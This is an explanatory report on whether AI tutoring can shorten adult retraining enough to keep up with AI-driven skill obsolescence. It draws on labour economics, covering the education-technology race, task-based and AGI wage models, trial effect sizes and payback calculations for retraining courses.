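# Can AI tutoring retrain workers as fast as AI makes their skills obsolete?

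## What AI tutoring, retraining and skill obsolescence mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now teach learners one at a time by explaining material, asking questions and correcting mistakes. AI can also do work that people once had to train for, which makes that training pay less. Economists have long described a race between education and technology, and AI now contributes to both. They track this race through the skill premium, which is how much more workers with a given level of education earn than workers without it.

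A customer service clerk in the United States, who answers questions, processes orders and handles complaints, might consider a six-month course in computer support. Her current occupation typically requires a high school diploma and brief on-the-job training. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, its median wage was $19.08 an hour in May 2023, and the Bureau projected a 5 percent fall in employment between 2022 and 2032. Computer support pays more, with a median of $29.59 an hour in 2024 according to the Bureau's *Computer Support Specialists*, but the Bureau expects employment there to fall too, by 3 percent between 2024 and 2034.

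An AI tutor might get her through the material in less than six months, but a few years later AI might also handle the requests she had learned to handle. She needs to know how her training time compares with the useful life of the skill. Training time runs from the start of the course to the first day in the new job, so it includes the job search. The useful life of a skill runs from learning it to the point where it no longer raises pay. Whether AI tutoring can retrain workers as fast as AI makes their skills obsolete is the same question for a whole workforce, and the clerk may face it again at 45 and at 52.

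AI may also speed up the learning of the same skills it makes obsolete. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) builds an economic model on this assumption. Its example is programming, where AI tutors make coding easier to learn while coding assistants take over the routine work that beginners used to do. A school that looks only at how well its pupils now learn to code will teach more coding, and pay for that skill will fall later, when it is too late to choose again. If this assumption holds, the skills people learn fastest with AI would also tend to be automated quickly, so fast learning doesn't show that a skill is worth learning.

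### How a skill loses value

*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) defines skill decay as the deterioration of a skill through infrequent use or none. Employers can also stop wanting a skill that a worker still has in full. For example, a company may replace the ordering system that a clerk knows thoroughly. Or the work may still be needed but a machine can do it more cheaply, as when software answers customers' questions for less than the clerk's wage.

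Sources define skill obsolescence slightly differently. Cedefop's *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012), a briefing note from the European Union's agency for vocational training, classes forgetting and bodily wear as "physical" obsolescence, and calls it "economic" obsolescence when a job no longer requires a skill or requires it less. *The economics of skills obsolescence* (De Grip and Van Loo, 2002) lists more causes, including new technology, reorganised workplaces and shifts in which industries employ people. In this report, skill obsolescence means only the economic kind, a fall in what a skill earns because technology or employers' needs have changed, though the worker still has the skill.

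Forgetting differs from obsolescence because practice can fix it. A nurse who returns after five years away can practise and recover most of the skill she lost, and employers will still pay for it. Practice doesn't help a clerk whose ordering system has been replaced, but the company still needs someone to use the new system, and she could learn it. Automation is worse in this respect. If software takes over the clerk's calls, there may be no related task left at her level, and the software may keep improving until it can also do whatever she learns next.

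A job's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure alone does not determine whether the job disappears. A clerk whose software drafts every reply has a highly exposed job, but her employer might either cut half the staff or keep everyone and answer the phone faster. If it abolishes her position, she becomes a displaced worker, meaning someone who lost a job because the work disappeared, not because of her own conduct. Official statistics often count a narrower group. *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, defines "long-tenured displaced workers" as employees aged 20 and over who had held the job for at least three years, and who lost or left it because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift.

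### What an AI tutor does

An AI tutor is software that teaches one learner at a time and adapts to what that learner says and does. The older kind, the intelligent tutoring system, relies on an explicit model of the subject and of what the learner knows. VanLehn, in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, describes such programs as two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop runs once per task and the inner loop once per step within it. In the clerk's course it might go like this:

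1. The program sets a task. A simulated office laptop cannot reach the network, and she has to find out why.
2. She takes a step, such as checking whether the laptop has a network address. The program compares the step with the correct moves and known errors in its model of the subject.
3. It responds. It may only mark the step right or wrong, or it may explain the particular error, or hint at what to try next.
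4. It revises its estimate of what she knows.
5. When she has solved the problem, it chooses the next one.

The estimate in the fourth step covers small units that VanLehn calls knowledge components, such as a fact, a rule or a procedure. One standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a probability of mastery for each unit. For example, the program might start with a 40 percent chance that she understands network addresses, a 10 percent chance that she will answer wrongly if she does, and a 20 percent chance that she will guess right if she doesn't. A correct answer then raises the chance that she understands them to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75 percent, while a wrong answer lowers it to about 8 percent. In either case, the program then adds a little because she may have learned something from the attempt.

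These numbers affect how fast someone learns because the program uses them to choose the next task. The simplest programs offer a menu or give everyone the same sequence. Under mastery learning, the program sets tasks from one unit until the learner has mastered it, so a quick learner finishes with fewer tasks. More elaborate systems choose tasks that combine many units the learner has mastered with one or two that she has not. VanLehn remarks that mastery learning mostly suits self-paced courses, since a class has to stay together. An adult retraining alone has no class to wait for, so this is where a tutor has the clearest chance of shortening the work.

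The inner loop distinguishes a tutor from an ordinary online course. VanLehn classes a program that marks only the final answer as computer-based training. The closest precedent he gives for the clerk is Sherlock, an on-the-job training system in which technicians looked for faults in simulated aircraft electronics. Sherlock interrupted only when a step would have badly damaged the equipment or hurt the learner. Afterwards, it could show the learner's steps beside an expert's.

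These systems took a lot of work to build. VanLehn estimates that a semester-long course with mastery learning may need 500 problems. *SocraticRepair* (2026) notes that such systems depended so heavily on knowledge of one subject that developers could hardly adapt them to another. This is a problem for retraining, because the subject may change before the software is ready.

Chatbot tutors remove most of that delay. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, observe that a developer can make a fluent tutor with a single prompt, whereas people once wrote every feedback rule by hand. The clerk could ask about a program released last month and describe her trouble in her own words. But a model trained to be correct will usually just give the answer, as Adak and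 colleagues also point out, while a good tutor often withholds it.

A chatbot also lacks a running record of what the learner has mastered, unless someone adds one. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, argue that without such a record a language model cannot reliably judge how a student's knowledge develops. They write about schools, but their argument does not depend on the learner's age. *DeepTutor* (2026) describes the same trade-off more mildly, with chatbots offering wide coverage and free conversation but putting less weight on a learner model that anyone can inspect. Some newer tutors reduce this trade-off by combining a chatbot with knowledge tracing or a lasting profile of the learner, as Adak and colleagues describe. "AI tutor" therefore covers programs that differ in the features that might make learning faster, and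 a finding about one kind may not apply to another.

### What retraining includes besides teaching

Retraining means teaching an adult the skills for a different job, or for a job whose tasks have changed. The psychologist Margaret Beier, quoted in *Retraining Workers for the Age of AI* (Frueh, 2025), uses "reskilling" for a new role and "upskilling" for the present one. The clerk who moves to computer support is reskilling, while a colleague who stays and learns to supervise the software that now takes the calls is upskilling. The colleague avoids several of the hurdles described below.

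Before any lesson, the clerk has to choose a field, and fast tutoring won't help her if she chooses the wrong one. The choice is hard because, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), predicting which specific skills new jobs will need has proved quite difficult beyond the very short run.

A worker who earns $19.08 an hour gives up nearly $20,000 in wages by studying full-time for six months, before any tuition. If she cannot afford that, she keeps her job and studies in the evenings, and the course takes a year or more. Her free hours then limit how fast she can retrain. A better tutor helps her learn more in each hour but does not give her more free time.

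She then needs a credential or other proof that an employer will accept. A tutor can prepare her for an examination, but the examining body sets the dates and employers decide what the certificate is worth. After that, she has to look for a job and find an employer who will take on a beginner. The workforce researcher Rachel Lipson, whom Frueh also quotes, discusses the whole transition from losing one job to starting another, and the social and psychological support people need to get through it.

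Suppose the course takes six months and the job search another four, so that training time is ten months. A tutor that taught everything in half the time would cut the total to seven months, a reduction of 30 percent. Other uses of AI might shorten the search. The National Academies expect predictive tools to point job seekers towards openings and courses that suit them. But these tools are not tutoring, and they do not create vacancies.

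Programmes differ in how many of these stages they handle. A sector programme is job training designed with employers in one industry, and it screens applicants and places trainees directly into jobs. The National Academies describe these programmes as lasting from several months to two years and combining occupational training with support services and close links to employers. Much other American training leaves workers to arrange these stages themselves. Most federally funded job training in the United States falls under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which can pay for a course at a college or private school but does not guarantee a job afterwards.

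### How to read a trial and an effect size

If the clerk finishes her course and earns more a year later, the course may be the reason, or she may be the sort of person who would have found better work anyway. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by lot to a programme or a comparison group. Because the groups differ at the outset only by chance, researchers can attribute later differences to the programme, within a margin of error.

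Suppose 2,000 people apply for a course. A lottery offers places to 1,000 of them, but only 600 attend. A year later, the people who were offered places, including the 400 who didn't attend, earn an average of $31,200 a year. The 1,000 who were not offered a place earn an average of $30,000, so the effect of the offer is $1,200 a year.

Researchers keep everyone in the group where the lottery put them, including those who were offered the course but did not attend, because dropping the absentees would make the comparison unfair. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. People who attend tend to have steadier lives or more drive, while the comparison group still includes people who would never have attended. Suppose the 600 who attended earn an average of $33,000 and the 400 who did not earn $28,500. The attenders earn $3,000 more than the comparison group, but all 1,000 people offered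 the course earn an average of only $1,200 more. If the offer did nothing for those who stayed away, the gain per person who attended is $1,200 divided by 0.6, or $2,000. The other $1,000 comes from differences between the attenders and the comparison group that existed before the course. For a government deciding whether to fund the course, the $1,200 figure is often more useful, because any real programme will have absentees.

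Chance could still account for some of the $1,200 difference. If yearly earnings in each group have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average) of $12,000, the margin of error is roughly $1,050 either way. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, it would be over $3,000, which is too large to show whether a course with an effect of this size works.

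An effect size is the difference between groups measured in standard deviations of the outcome, which lets readers compare results from different tests. The $1,200 difference is an effect size of 0.1 SD. Suppose the same applicants also take a test of computer skills, and those offered a place average 70 points while the others average 65, with a standard deviation of 20. The effect size is 5/20, or 0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 60th percentile.

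An effect size depends on how much scores vary. If the applicants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the same five points would have counted as 0.5 SD, even though nobody would have learned more. An effect size on a test also doesn't measure pay or, by itself, speed. Two tutors can each raise scores by 0.25 SD, one in three weeks and the other in six months, so comparing their speed requires knowing how many hours the learners spent.

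Trials compare people who were offered a course with people who were not. If a graduate takes a vacancy that somebody else would have filled, the result includes her gain but usually not the other person's loss. This hardly matters when a course trains 600 people in a large city, but it could matter a great deal if AI displaced many thousands of clerks at once and they all trained for the same openings.

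## Wage theory: the race between education and technology

In the race economists describe, new machines and methods keep raising employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges keep raising the supply. The skill premium rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the idea in 1974, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz made it the theme of their 2008 book on American schooling and pay. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) took the figures back to 1825 and forward to 2017.

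### Two centuries of schooling and pay

The first representative American sample with data on both schooling and earnings dates from 1915. To study the nineteenth century, Autor and colleagues therefore compared the pay of office clerks, who typically needed high school, with that of production workers, who typically did not. The clerks' pay advantage grew between the 1820s and 1914, because large enterprises needed more office staff and few young Americans had access to a high school. High schools then spread quickly from about 1910, and the premium for finishing one fell considerably between 1914 and 1960.

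The college premium fell until 1950, recovered, dipped in the 1970s and then rose sharply. College-educated workers earned about 49 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and about 96 percent more in 2017.

Growth in schooling had slowed in the meantime. Americans born in 1876 averaged 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1951 averaged 13.2, a gain of about two years per generation. Those born in 1987 averaged 14.3 years, only 0.88 of a year more than their parents by Autor and colleagues' estimate. In *Long-Run Changes in the U.S. Wage Structure*, Goldin and Katz (2007) had already identified this slowdown as a major cause of the widening pay gap. They argued that technology had favoured educated workers for at least a century, and that for most of that time schooling had more than kept up with the demand for them.

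### The wage equation

The model behind these claims divides workers into two groups, skilled (S) and unskilled (U). In the American version, the skilled group consists of college graduates and half of those with some college. If employers pay each group what one more worker of that kind would add to output, then

ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(L_S / L_U)]

The left side is the skill premium, the logarithm of the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. L_S and L_U are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour. D is the relative demand for skilled workers, which rises when technology makes them more useful relative to unskilled workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the two groups replace each other. If σ is high, employers can easily use graduates in place of other workers, so extra graduates hardly lower the premium, whereas if σ is low, the extra graduates find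 work only at noticeably lower pay.

Suppose graduates earn $30 an hour and everyone else $20, σ is 1.6, and the number of graduates relative to others rises by 10 percent. The logarithm of 1.1 is 0.095, and dividing by 1.6 gives 0.06, so the wage ratio falls by about 6 percent, from 1.5 to 1.41. If the others still earn $20, graduates earn about $28.30. With a σ of 2.5, at the top of the usual range of estimates, the ratio would fall by less than 4 percent. If technology had also raised D by 10 percent, the wage ratio would not have changed.

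Autor and colleagues estimated σ at 1.62 and used it to work out how fast demand must have grown. Their figures, in approximate percent per year, are these:

| Period | Relative supply of graduates | Relative demand for graduates | College wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.57 | 1.66 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.63 | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
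| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |
| 1914–2017 | 2.60 | 2.68 | 0.04 |

Over the whole century, the supply of educated workers and the demand for them grew at nearly the same rate. Autor and colleagues compare the years after 1979 with the four decades before, and attribute 62 percent of the upward turn in the wage premium for education to slower growth in supply and 38 percent to faster growth in demand.

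The demand column deserves some caution because the economists can't observe relative demand directly. They infer it from the other two columns, so the table would add up whatever had happened. A better test is whether a smooth trend in demand, combined with the actual supply of graduates, can reproduce the premium. Together they account for about 95 percent of its variation, although the trend has to change pace after 1959 and again after 1992. The second change is a slowdown, which is odd for a period of rapid computerisation.

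Canada provides a separate test of the equation. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, the transcript of a session at the 2025 Jackson Hole symposium, Katz said that Canada had seen much the same changes in technology and demand as the United States but had kept expanding higher education, and that inequality there did not grow in the same way. The equation predicts this result, though the two countries also differ in other ways, such as how they set wages.

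*Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025), Katz's paper for that symposium, acknowledges that rising returns to education explain less of the growth in American wage inequality than they used to. They account for 75 percent of the growth between 1980 and 2000 but, by Katz's updated figures, only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. Much of the recent growth has been among graduates, which a two-group model can't explain because it treats all graduates as one kind of worker.

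### New cohorts and working adults

For education to win the race, technology must raise demand for skills that schools know how to teach, and do so slowly enough for schools to respond. *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026) argues that economists rarely state their underlying assumption that education will remain a working way for the next generation to adapt. When factories replaced artisans, schools trained engineers, and when computers replaced clerks, universities trained programmers. In both cases, it was mostly the next generation that adapted, rather than the displaced workers.

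The share of workers with degrees rises slowly when it depends on young people replacing retirees. Suppose 30 percent of workers have degrees, half of all young people now get one, and one worker in forty retires each year. After a year, 30.5 percent of workers have degrees, and the ratio of graduates to others has risen by 2.4 percent. That is close to the average for the past century, and it was enough because demand grew at a similar pace. If AI raised the relative demand for graduates by 10 percent in a year, the share would have to reach 32 percent to hold the graduate wage premium steady. In a workforce of 160 million, about 2.5 million adults already at work would have to earn degrees to make up the difference.

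Those adults are in a different position from school-leavers. When a typist retires and a young programmer starts work, one skill replaces another without anyone having to change occupation. The typist used her skill until she retired, and the programmer has about forty years to use his. The customer service clerk has to give up a skill she already has, along with the pay that came with her experience, and she has fewer years left to benefit from the new one. Most of the adjustment in the race came from one generation replacing another, so a century of figures on it provides little evidence of how quickly people like her can change occupation.

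If AI tutors could help adults learn a new occupation in much less time, the supply of skilled workers would depend less on young workers replacing older ones. The equation also implies that as clerks leave for skilled work, the wage premium for that work falls, because the clerks who never retrained become scarcer and earn more relative to skilled workers.

### When technology takes over the skilled part of a job

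In the two-group model, technology makes one kind of worker more useful than the other, but machines never take over particular tasks. In *What Does Human Capital Do?*, a review of Goldin and Katz's book, Acemoglu and Autor (2012) credited the framework with explaining many broad trends but listed puzzles of recent decades that it could not explain. In task-based models, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop, production consists of tasks, and either people or machines perform each one, depending on which is cheaper.

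When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose the share of output they earned from it, which lowers their wages. Cheaper production also raises demand for the tasks that remain, which raises wages. The net effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. Say a clerk handles a call for $5. If software does it for $4.50, she loses the work and the company saves 10 percent, too little to lower prices much or pay for new services. If the software does it for 50 cents, she still loses the work, but the company saves 90 percent, and some of that money will pay for other people's labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that saves so little "so-so automation". Katz named it as his worst case for AI at Jackson Hole, according to the Kansas City Fed transcript.

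New tasks can make up for lost ones. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. Such work pays more because few people yet have the expertise for it. A retraining course can benefit from that scarcity only if someone already knows what the new work involves and can write the lessons. The scarcity may be gone by the time the course is widely available.

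Wages and employment also depend on which of a job's tasks disappear. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations that computers changed at about the same time. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problems that needed judgement. Their mean real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour between 1980 and 2018, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as checking goods against specifications and computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

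Autor and Thompson's explanation rests on the fact that a worker usually has to do all the tasks in a job. If an occupation loses its easy tasks, only people who can do the hard ones still qualify, so it shrinks and pays better. If it loses its hard tasks, almost anyone can enter, so it grows and pays worse. To test this across 303 occupations, they scored each task by the words in its official description, treating rare words peculiar to one trade as a sign of specialised knowledge. They then compared the task lists of 1977 and 2018. Pay rose, relative to the rest of the economy, in occupations that had lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, and fell where the reverse had happened. Employment moved the opposite way. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that more productive clerks had met all the demand for their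 work.

This makes it hard for the clerk who wants to move into computer support to judge what a course is worth. AI might take over password resets and leave technicians with the faults nobody has seen before. Pay would then rise, but six months of training might no longer be enough. If she needed a year instead, a tutor that doubled her learning speed would only bring the time back to six months. Or AI might diagnose the faults and leave technicians to plug in cables and calm people down. She could then start after a few weeks of training, but at lower pay, and employers would not pay for much of what the course had taught her.

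Older software mostly threatened routine work, because a programmer had to write out every step. Katz points out that machine learning infers the steps from examples, so it can take over work that has no written instructions. That exposes expert tasks too, including many that people went to college to learn. In the race model, D would then fall. Education would still increase the supply of graduates, but employers would want their skills less.

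### When AI can do nearly all work

In every model so far, displaced workers can find other work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform all the tasks that humans can, would remove that assumption. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* ranks tasks by complexity and models a race between automation, which takes over increasingly complex tasks, and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. Education is not part of the model. If enough tasks remain at ever higher levels of complexity, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks humans can do, and automation reaches it, wages collapse. Wages may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment and too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Training can help workers move to more complex tasks only while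 there are such tasks left for people to do.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would set wages in such an economy. He assumes that AGI can reproduce any human work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, the wage for a skill that competes with AI is

wage = A × CEU

where CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to reproduce the most demanding work that people with that skill do, and A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. Nobody will pay a person more than the computer would cost. If the computing needed to copy an hour of the clerk's work is worth $8, and for an hour of computer support $12, those are the two wages.

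This formula does not include the number of people who have each skill. In Tinbergen's race, training more technicians narrows the pay gap between technicians and clerks. Here technicians earn one and a half times as much as clerks whether a thousand people retrain or a million do. The clerk could still gain $4 an hour by retraining, so education keeps some private value. But a faster tutor could not bring back the extra pay that technicians once earned because only they could do the work. Restrepo finds that this scarcity premium disappears when AI takes over the last task that required the skill. The wage drops suddenly if better algorithms, rather than more computing power, make the takeover possible. He allows that people may keep some work that is not essential to growth, such as hospitality and live performance, but the cost of automating that work still caps their pay.

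In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero, yet total wages end up higher than before AGI, because workers could otherwise withdraw to an economy without AI and earn what they earned before. In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider this gain "much less assured". They note that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation at all, and that it is unclear whether workers would gain in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The result also requires that labour and computing power be the only scarce resources. If people without AI had to bid against AI companies for land or energy, they might not be able to live as before. However, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian also point out that AI may remain more expensive than people at many tasks long after it becomes capable of them, which would give retrained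 workers more time to use what they had learned.

Katz seems to fear an AI that is barely better than a clerk, while Korinek seems to fear one that is better than people at everything. They disagree about whether there will be other work for people to do. At Jackson Hole, the economist Chad Jones asked what would employ displaced workers, as manufacturing once employed displaced farmers, if AI took over most cognitive work and robots kept improving. Katz answered that highly productive AI would create new kinds of jobs and industries, but said he did not know the net effect. His answer holds as long as people remain better or cheaper than AI at some of the new tasks. History supports that expectation for past machines, but none of them could also learn the new tasks.

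In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accepts that the limiting case is possible. If AI becomes a general substitute for human labour across most of the economy, Anthropic (2026) writes, "realistic combinations of retraining, job matching, and mobility policy may fail" to bring about stable full employment. In that case it would support government rules that slow displacement and apply to all firms, so that none loses by holding back. For milder disruption it still recommends grants for training tied to particular employers and industries. The admission is notable because Anthropic sells the technology, but it is not independent evidence, since the framework takes its scenario of collapsing wages from Korinek and Suh.

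General substitution is also only one end of the range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy up to 2030 in which displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In an economy like that, how fast people can retrain still matters a great deal.

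### Whether education keeps its value

In the September essay *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Eric Hanushek (2026) argues that educated people earn more largely because they have learned how to solve problems and how to learn, so they adapt better to change. Because AI will bring a great deal of change, he thinks the race between education and technology will go on much as before, with educated workers earning even more and less-skilled workers falling behind. He expects AI to complement high skills and replace low ones, and he doubts that skilled trades are safe, since machines can take over welding and long-distance trucking too.

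Hanushek's argument about adaptability is stronger than his claim that AI complements high skills. It does not depend on which particular skills survive, and it matters for retraining because someone who reads well and is at ease with numbers will get through almost any course sooner. It would fail only if there were little left to adapt to. The claim about high skills is the one in dispute, and for it he relies on the record of earlier technologies. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) describes some contrary evidence from a study in which highly educated people did much better than others at a workplace-style exercise, but lost much of that advantage when everyone could use AI. One exercise isn't enough to establish what employers will pay for. If the result held widely, though, AI would shrink the premium by making schooling less necessary, and less-educated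 workers might gain without any retraining.

Education can also keep its value and still leave people worse off. Suppose each further step in skill multiplies pay by 1.2, starting from $20,000. The first step adds $4,000 a year, while the eleventh adds nearly $25,000. If every step takes about the same effort, anyone for whom the first is worthwhile should continue until they run out of money or energy, and better technology makes each step worth more. Output and inequality both rise. But when part of the reward comes from outranking others, as when many applicants compete for a few well-paid jobs, much of the extra study cancels out because rivals study more too. AI tutors would then make each step quicker without shortening anyone's studies, because employers could ask for more steps. How far this happens depends on how much of a course makes the worker better at the job and how much only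 helps her outrank other applicants.

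## Investment theory: when a course pays off before its skill loses value

Even if educated workers as a group keep their advantage, a particular course can be a bad investment. The worker gives up time and money now for higher pay later, and her return depends on how long the higher pay lasts.

### When training keeps pace

Training keeps pace with obsolescence if training time shrinks at least in proportion to the useful life of the skill. With T for training time and L for useful life, the condition is

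T_new / T_old ≤ L_new / L_old

Suppose a worker spends a year learning a skill and finding a job that uses it, and the skill then raises her pay for five years. If the skill's useful life falls to two and a half years, the training and job search together have to fall to six months, or she will spend a larger share of her time preparing for work instead of getting paid for it.

If an AI tutor cut a course from 35 weeks to 16, the lengths of the two courses in one trial of an AI tutor for job training, training time would fall to 46 percent of what it was, not counting the job search. That would offset a fall in the skill's useful life to 46 percent of its former length. A worker whose skill used to last five years would be no worse off if it now lasted two years and three months, but she would be worse off than before if it lasted only two years.

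The job search makes the condition harder to meet, because a tutor cannot shorten the search. Half of the unemployed full-time workers in November 2026 had been looking for at least 15 weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026). Adding 15 weeks to both courses gives training times of 50 and 31 weeks, so the faster course offsets a fall in a skill's useful life only if the new life is at least 62 percent of the old. Even if a tutor taught everything instantly, the search would still take 15 weeks, or 30 percent of the original 50.

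The 15-week figure is only a rough guide because it covers searches still in progress and includes all unemployed full-time workers, few of whom had just finished a course. The average was higher, at 30.7 weeks, because some people search for a very long time. Among the 3.3 million long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 18.3 percent were unemployed in January 2026 and another 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work. For workers who remain without a job, a course that ends 19 weeks sooner may make little difference.

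Searching for a job also uses up part of the skill's useful life, so training time must shrink at least in proportion to that life. A 15-week search takes up 6 percent of a useful life of five years, but 12 percent if the skill lasts only two and a half.

### The payback rule

A course can keep pace in this sense and still cost more than it returns. Suppose it raises pay by g dollars a year at first, and this gain shrinks at a steady rate d as the skill loses value. Money that arrives later is also worth less today, because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime. Economists allow for this with a discount rate, r. In today's money, the yearly gain after t years is g × e^(−(r+d)t), and the sum over all future years is

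value of the course = g / (r + d)

The course breaks even when this value equals its cost, C, so the highest decay rate at which it can recover that cost is d = g/C − r. The gain's half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, is 0.693/d.

Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* puts the average gain from American job training at roughly $1,000 a year for each person offered a place, and the cost at about $13,000. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the course breaks even only if d, the rate at which the gain shrinks, is below 1,000/13,000 − 0.03, or 4.7 percent a year. At that rate the gain halves in about 15 years, so someone who trained in 2011 would still need to be getting half of the original gain in 2026.

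A cheaper course or a larger gain changes the answer:

| Cost | First-year gain | Fastest decay that breaks even | Half-life needed | Useful life needed if the gain stays whole, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000 | $1,000 | 4.7% a year | 14.8 years | 16.5 years |
| $6,500 | $1,000 | 12.4% a year | 5.6 years | 7.2 years |
| $13,000 | $5,000 | 35.5% a year | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| $6,500 | $5,000 | 73.9% a year | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |

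The last column assumes that AI takes over a skill all at once, as can happen in Restrepo's model, so the worker gets the full gain until then.

Raising the gain to $5,000 helps much more than halving the cost. A tutor would halve the cost only if it halved every part, including recruitment and job-search help. If teaching accounts for half of the $13,000 and a tutor halves that part, the course still costs $9,750, and the gain needs a half-life of nearly ten years. A gain of $5,000 a year is at the low end of what a few successful sector programmes have achieved, according to Workshift, a newsletter on education and work. Better tutoring doesn't replace the screening and employer involvement that distinguish those programmes.

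Speed matters more when skills lose value quickly. If the material starts to age as soon as it is written, a six-month course loses some of its value before the learner finishes. The loss is about 4 percent at a decay rate of 4.7 percent and about 17 percent at a rate of 35.5 percent. At the higher rate, a tutor that halved the time would avoid roughly half of the loss.

### Forgone pay, age and retirement

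The payback figures leave out the pay a worker gives up while studying. The customer service clerk would lose nearly $20,000 over six months, raising the full cost of a $13,000 course to about $33,000. A gain of $1,000 a year would then have to last practically forever, and even $5,000 a year would need a half-life of almost six years. If she has already lost her job, she gives up only what she would have earned by looking for work instead of studying.

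Leung and Pei (2023) used state records to compare unemployed workers in Ohio who enrolled in colleges and other postsecondary institutions with similar people who did not enrol. Those who enrolled earned less for the first two years after enrolment and 6 percent more three to four years after it. The gains came from people who changed industry, particularly to healthcare. The comparison was not randomized, but if the estimates are right and AI took over such a skill four years after enrolment, the worker would have had only about two years of higher pay to make up for two years of lower pay.

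Retirement ends the gain from retraining just as obsolescence does. If a course costs $13,000 and brings a gain of $1,000 a year, a worker needs 16.5 years to break even on a skill that never loses value. Someone who plans to retire at 65 would have to start before about 48. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that retraining for another occupation might not suit older displaced workers, partly because they have few working years left (openparliament.ca). The witness thought strengthening their more generally applicable skills would pay off better.

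However, age matters less when skills lose value quickly, because even young workers don't benefit for long. If a $5,000 gain halves every two years, a 58-year-old with seven working years left still gets 93 percent of what a much younger worker would get from the same course. Rapid obsolescence would still make retraining a worse investment for everyone.

### Learning on the job against obsolescence

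The payback formula treats a skill as fixed once the course ends, but people go on learning at work. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, model the return to experience as a race between that learning and obsolescence. In year t of a career, a worker earns

w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

H is the skill a worker learned before starting, a is the skill she adds each year on the job, and w is what the career pays per unit of skill. Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year, which she has to learn from scratch.

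Suppose H is 100, a is 8, and a career replaces 2 percent of its tasks each year. After ten years, her learning has brought her to 180, obsolescence has removed 18 percent of that, and her pay is 47 percent higher than when she started. If the career replaces 6 percent of its tasks each year, the same learning leaves her pay 3 percent lower than at the start. Her pay peaks after about four years and then declines, because eight units of learning are a shrinking percentage of what she already knows, while obsolescence removes 6 percent every year.

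The model predicts that experience will pay less in fast-changing careers and that some workers will leave them. The quickest learners should be especially likely to leave, because what they learn accumulates better in a job that changes slowly.

To test these predictions, Deming and Noray used job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation's skill requirements changed, and compared the pay of American graduates of different ages. Graduates in fast-changing subjects earned about 30 percent more than those in slower-changing ones at age 24, but only 20 percent more at 50. The two groups of subjects differ about as much as computer science and history. Without education graduates, many of whom become teachers on fixed pay scales, the premium fell from 52 percent at 24 to 16 percent at 50.

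Those figures imply a half-life of about 44 years if education graduates are included and 15 years if they are not. The shorter half-life is close to what an average retraining course needs to break even. The comparison is loose because the figures are for four-year degrees and are percentages of salary, which shrink more slowly in dollars as salaries grow. But the data end in 2017, before chatbots could write code, and even then a course in a fast-changing field had little margin for breaking even.

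The pattern of who leaves these fields also fits the model. About 59 percent of computer science and engineering graduates worked in those fields at age 26, compared with 41 percent at age 50. High scorers on an aptitude test were more likely than others to work in science and technology jobs at 23, but most of that difference had disappeared by 34. However, most of the graduates who left the field went into management, so they may have left because they were promoted rather than because their skills were becoming obsolete. Deming and Noray acknowledge that career ladders and training opportunities also affect how pay grows.

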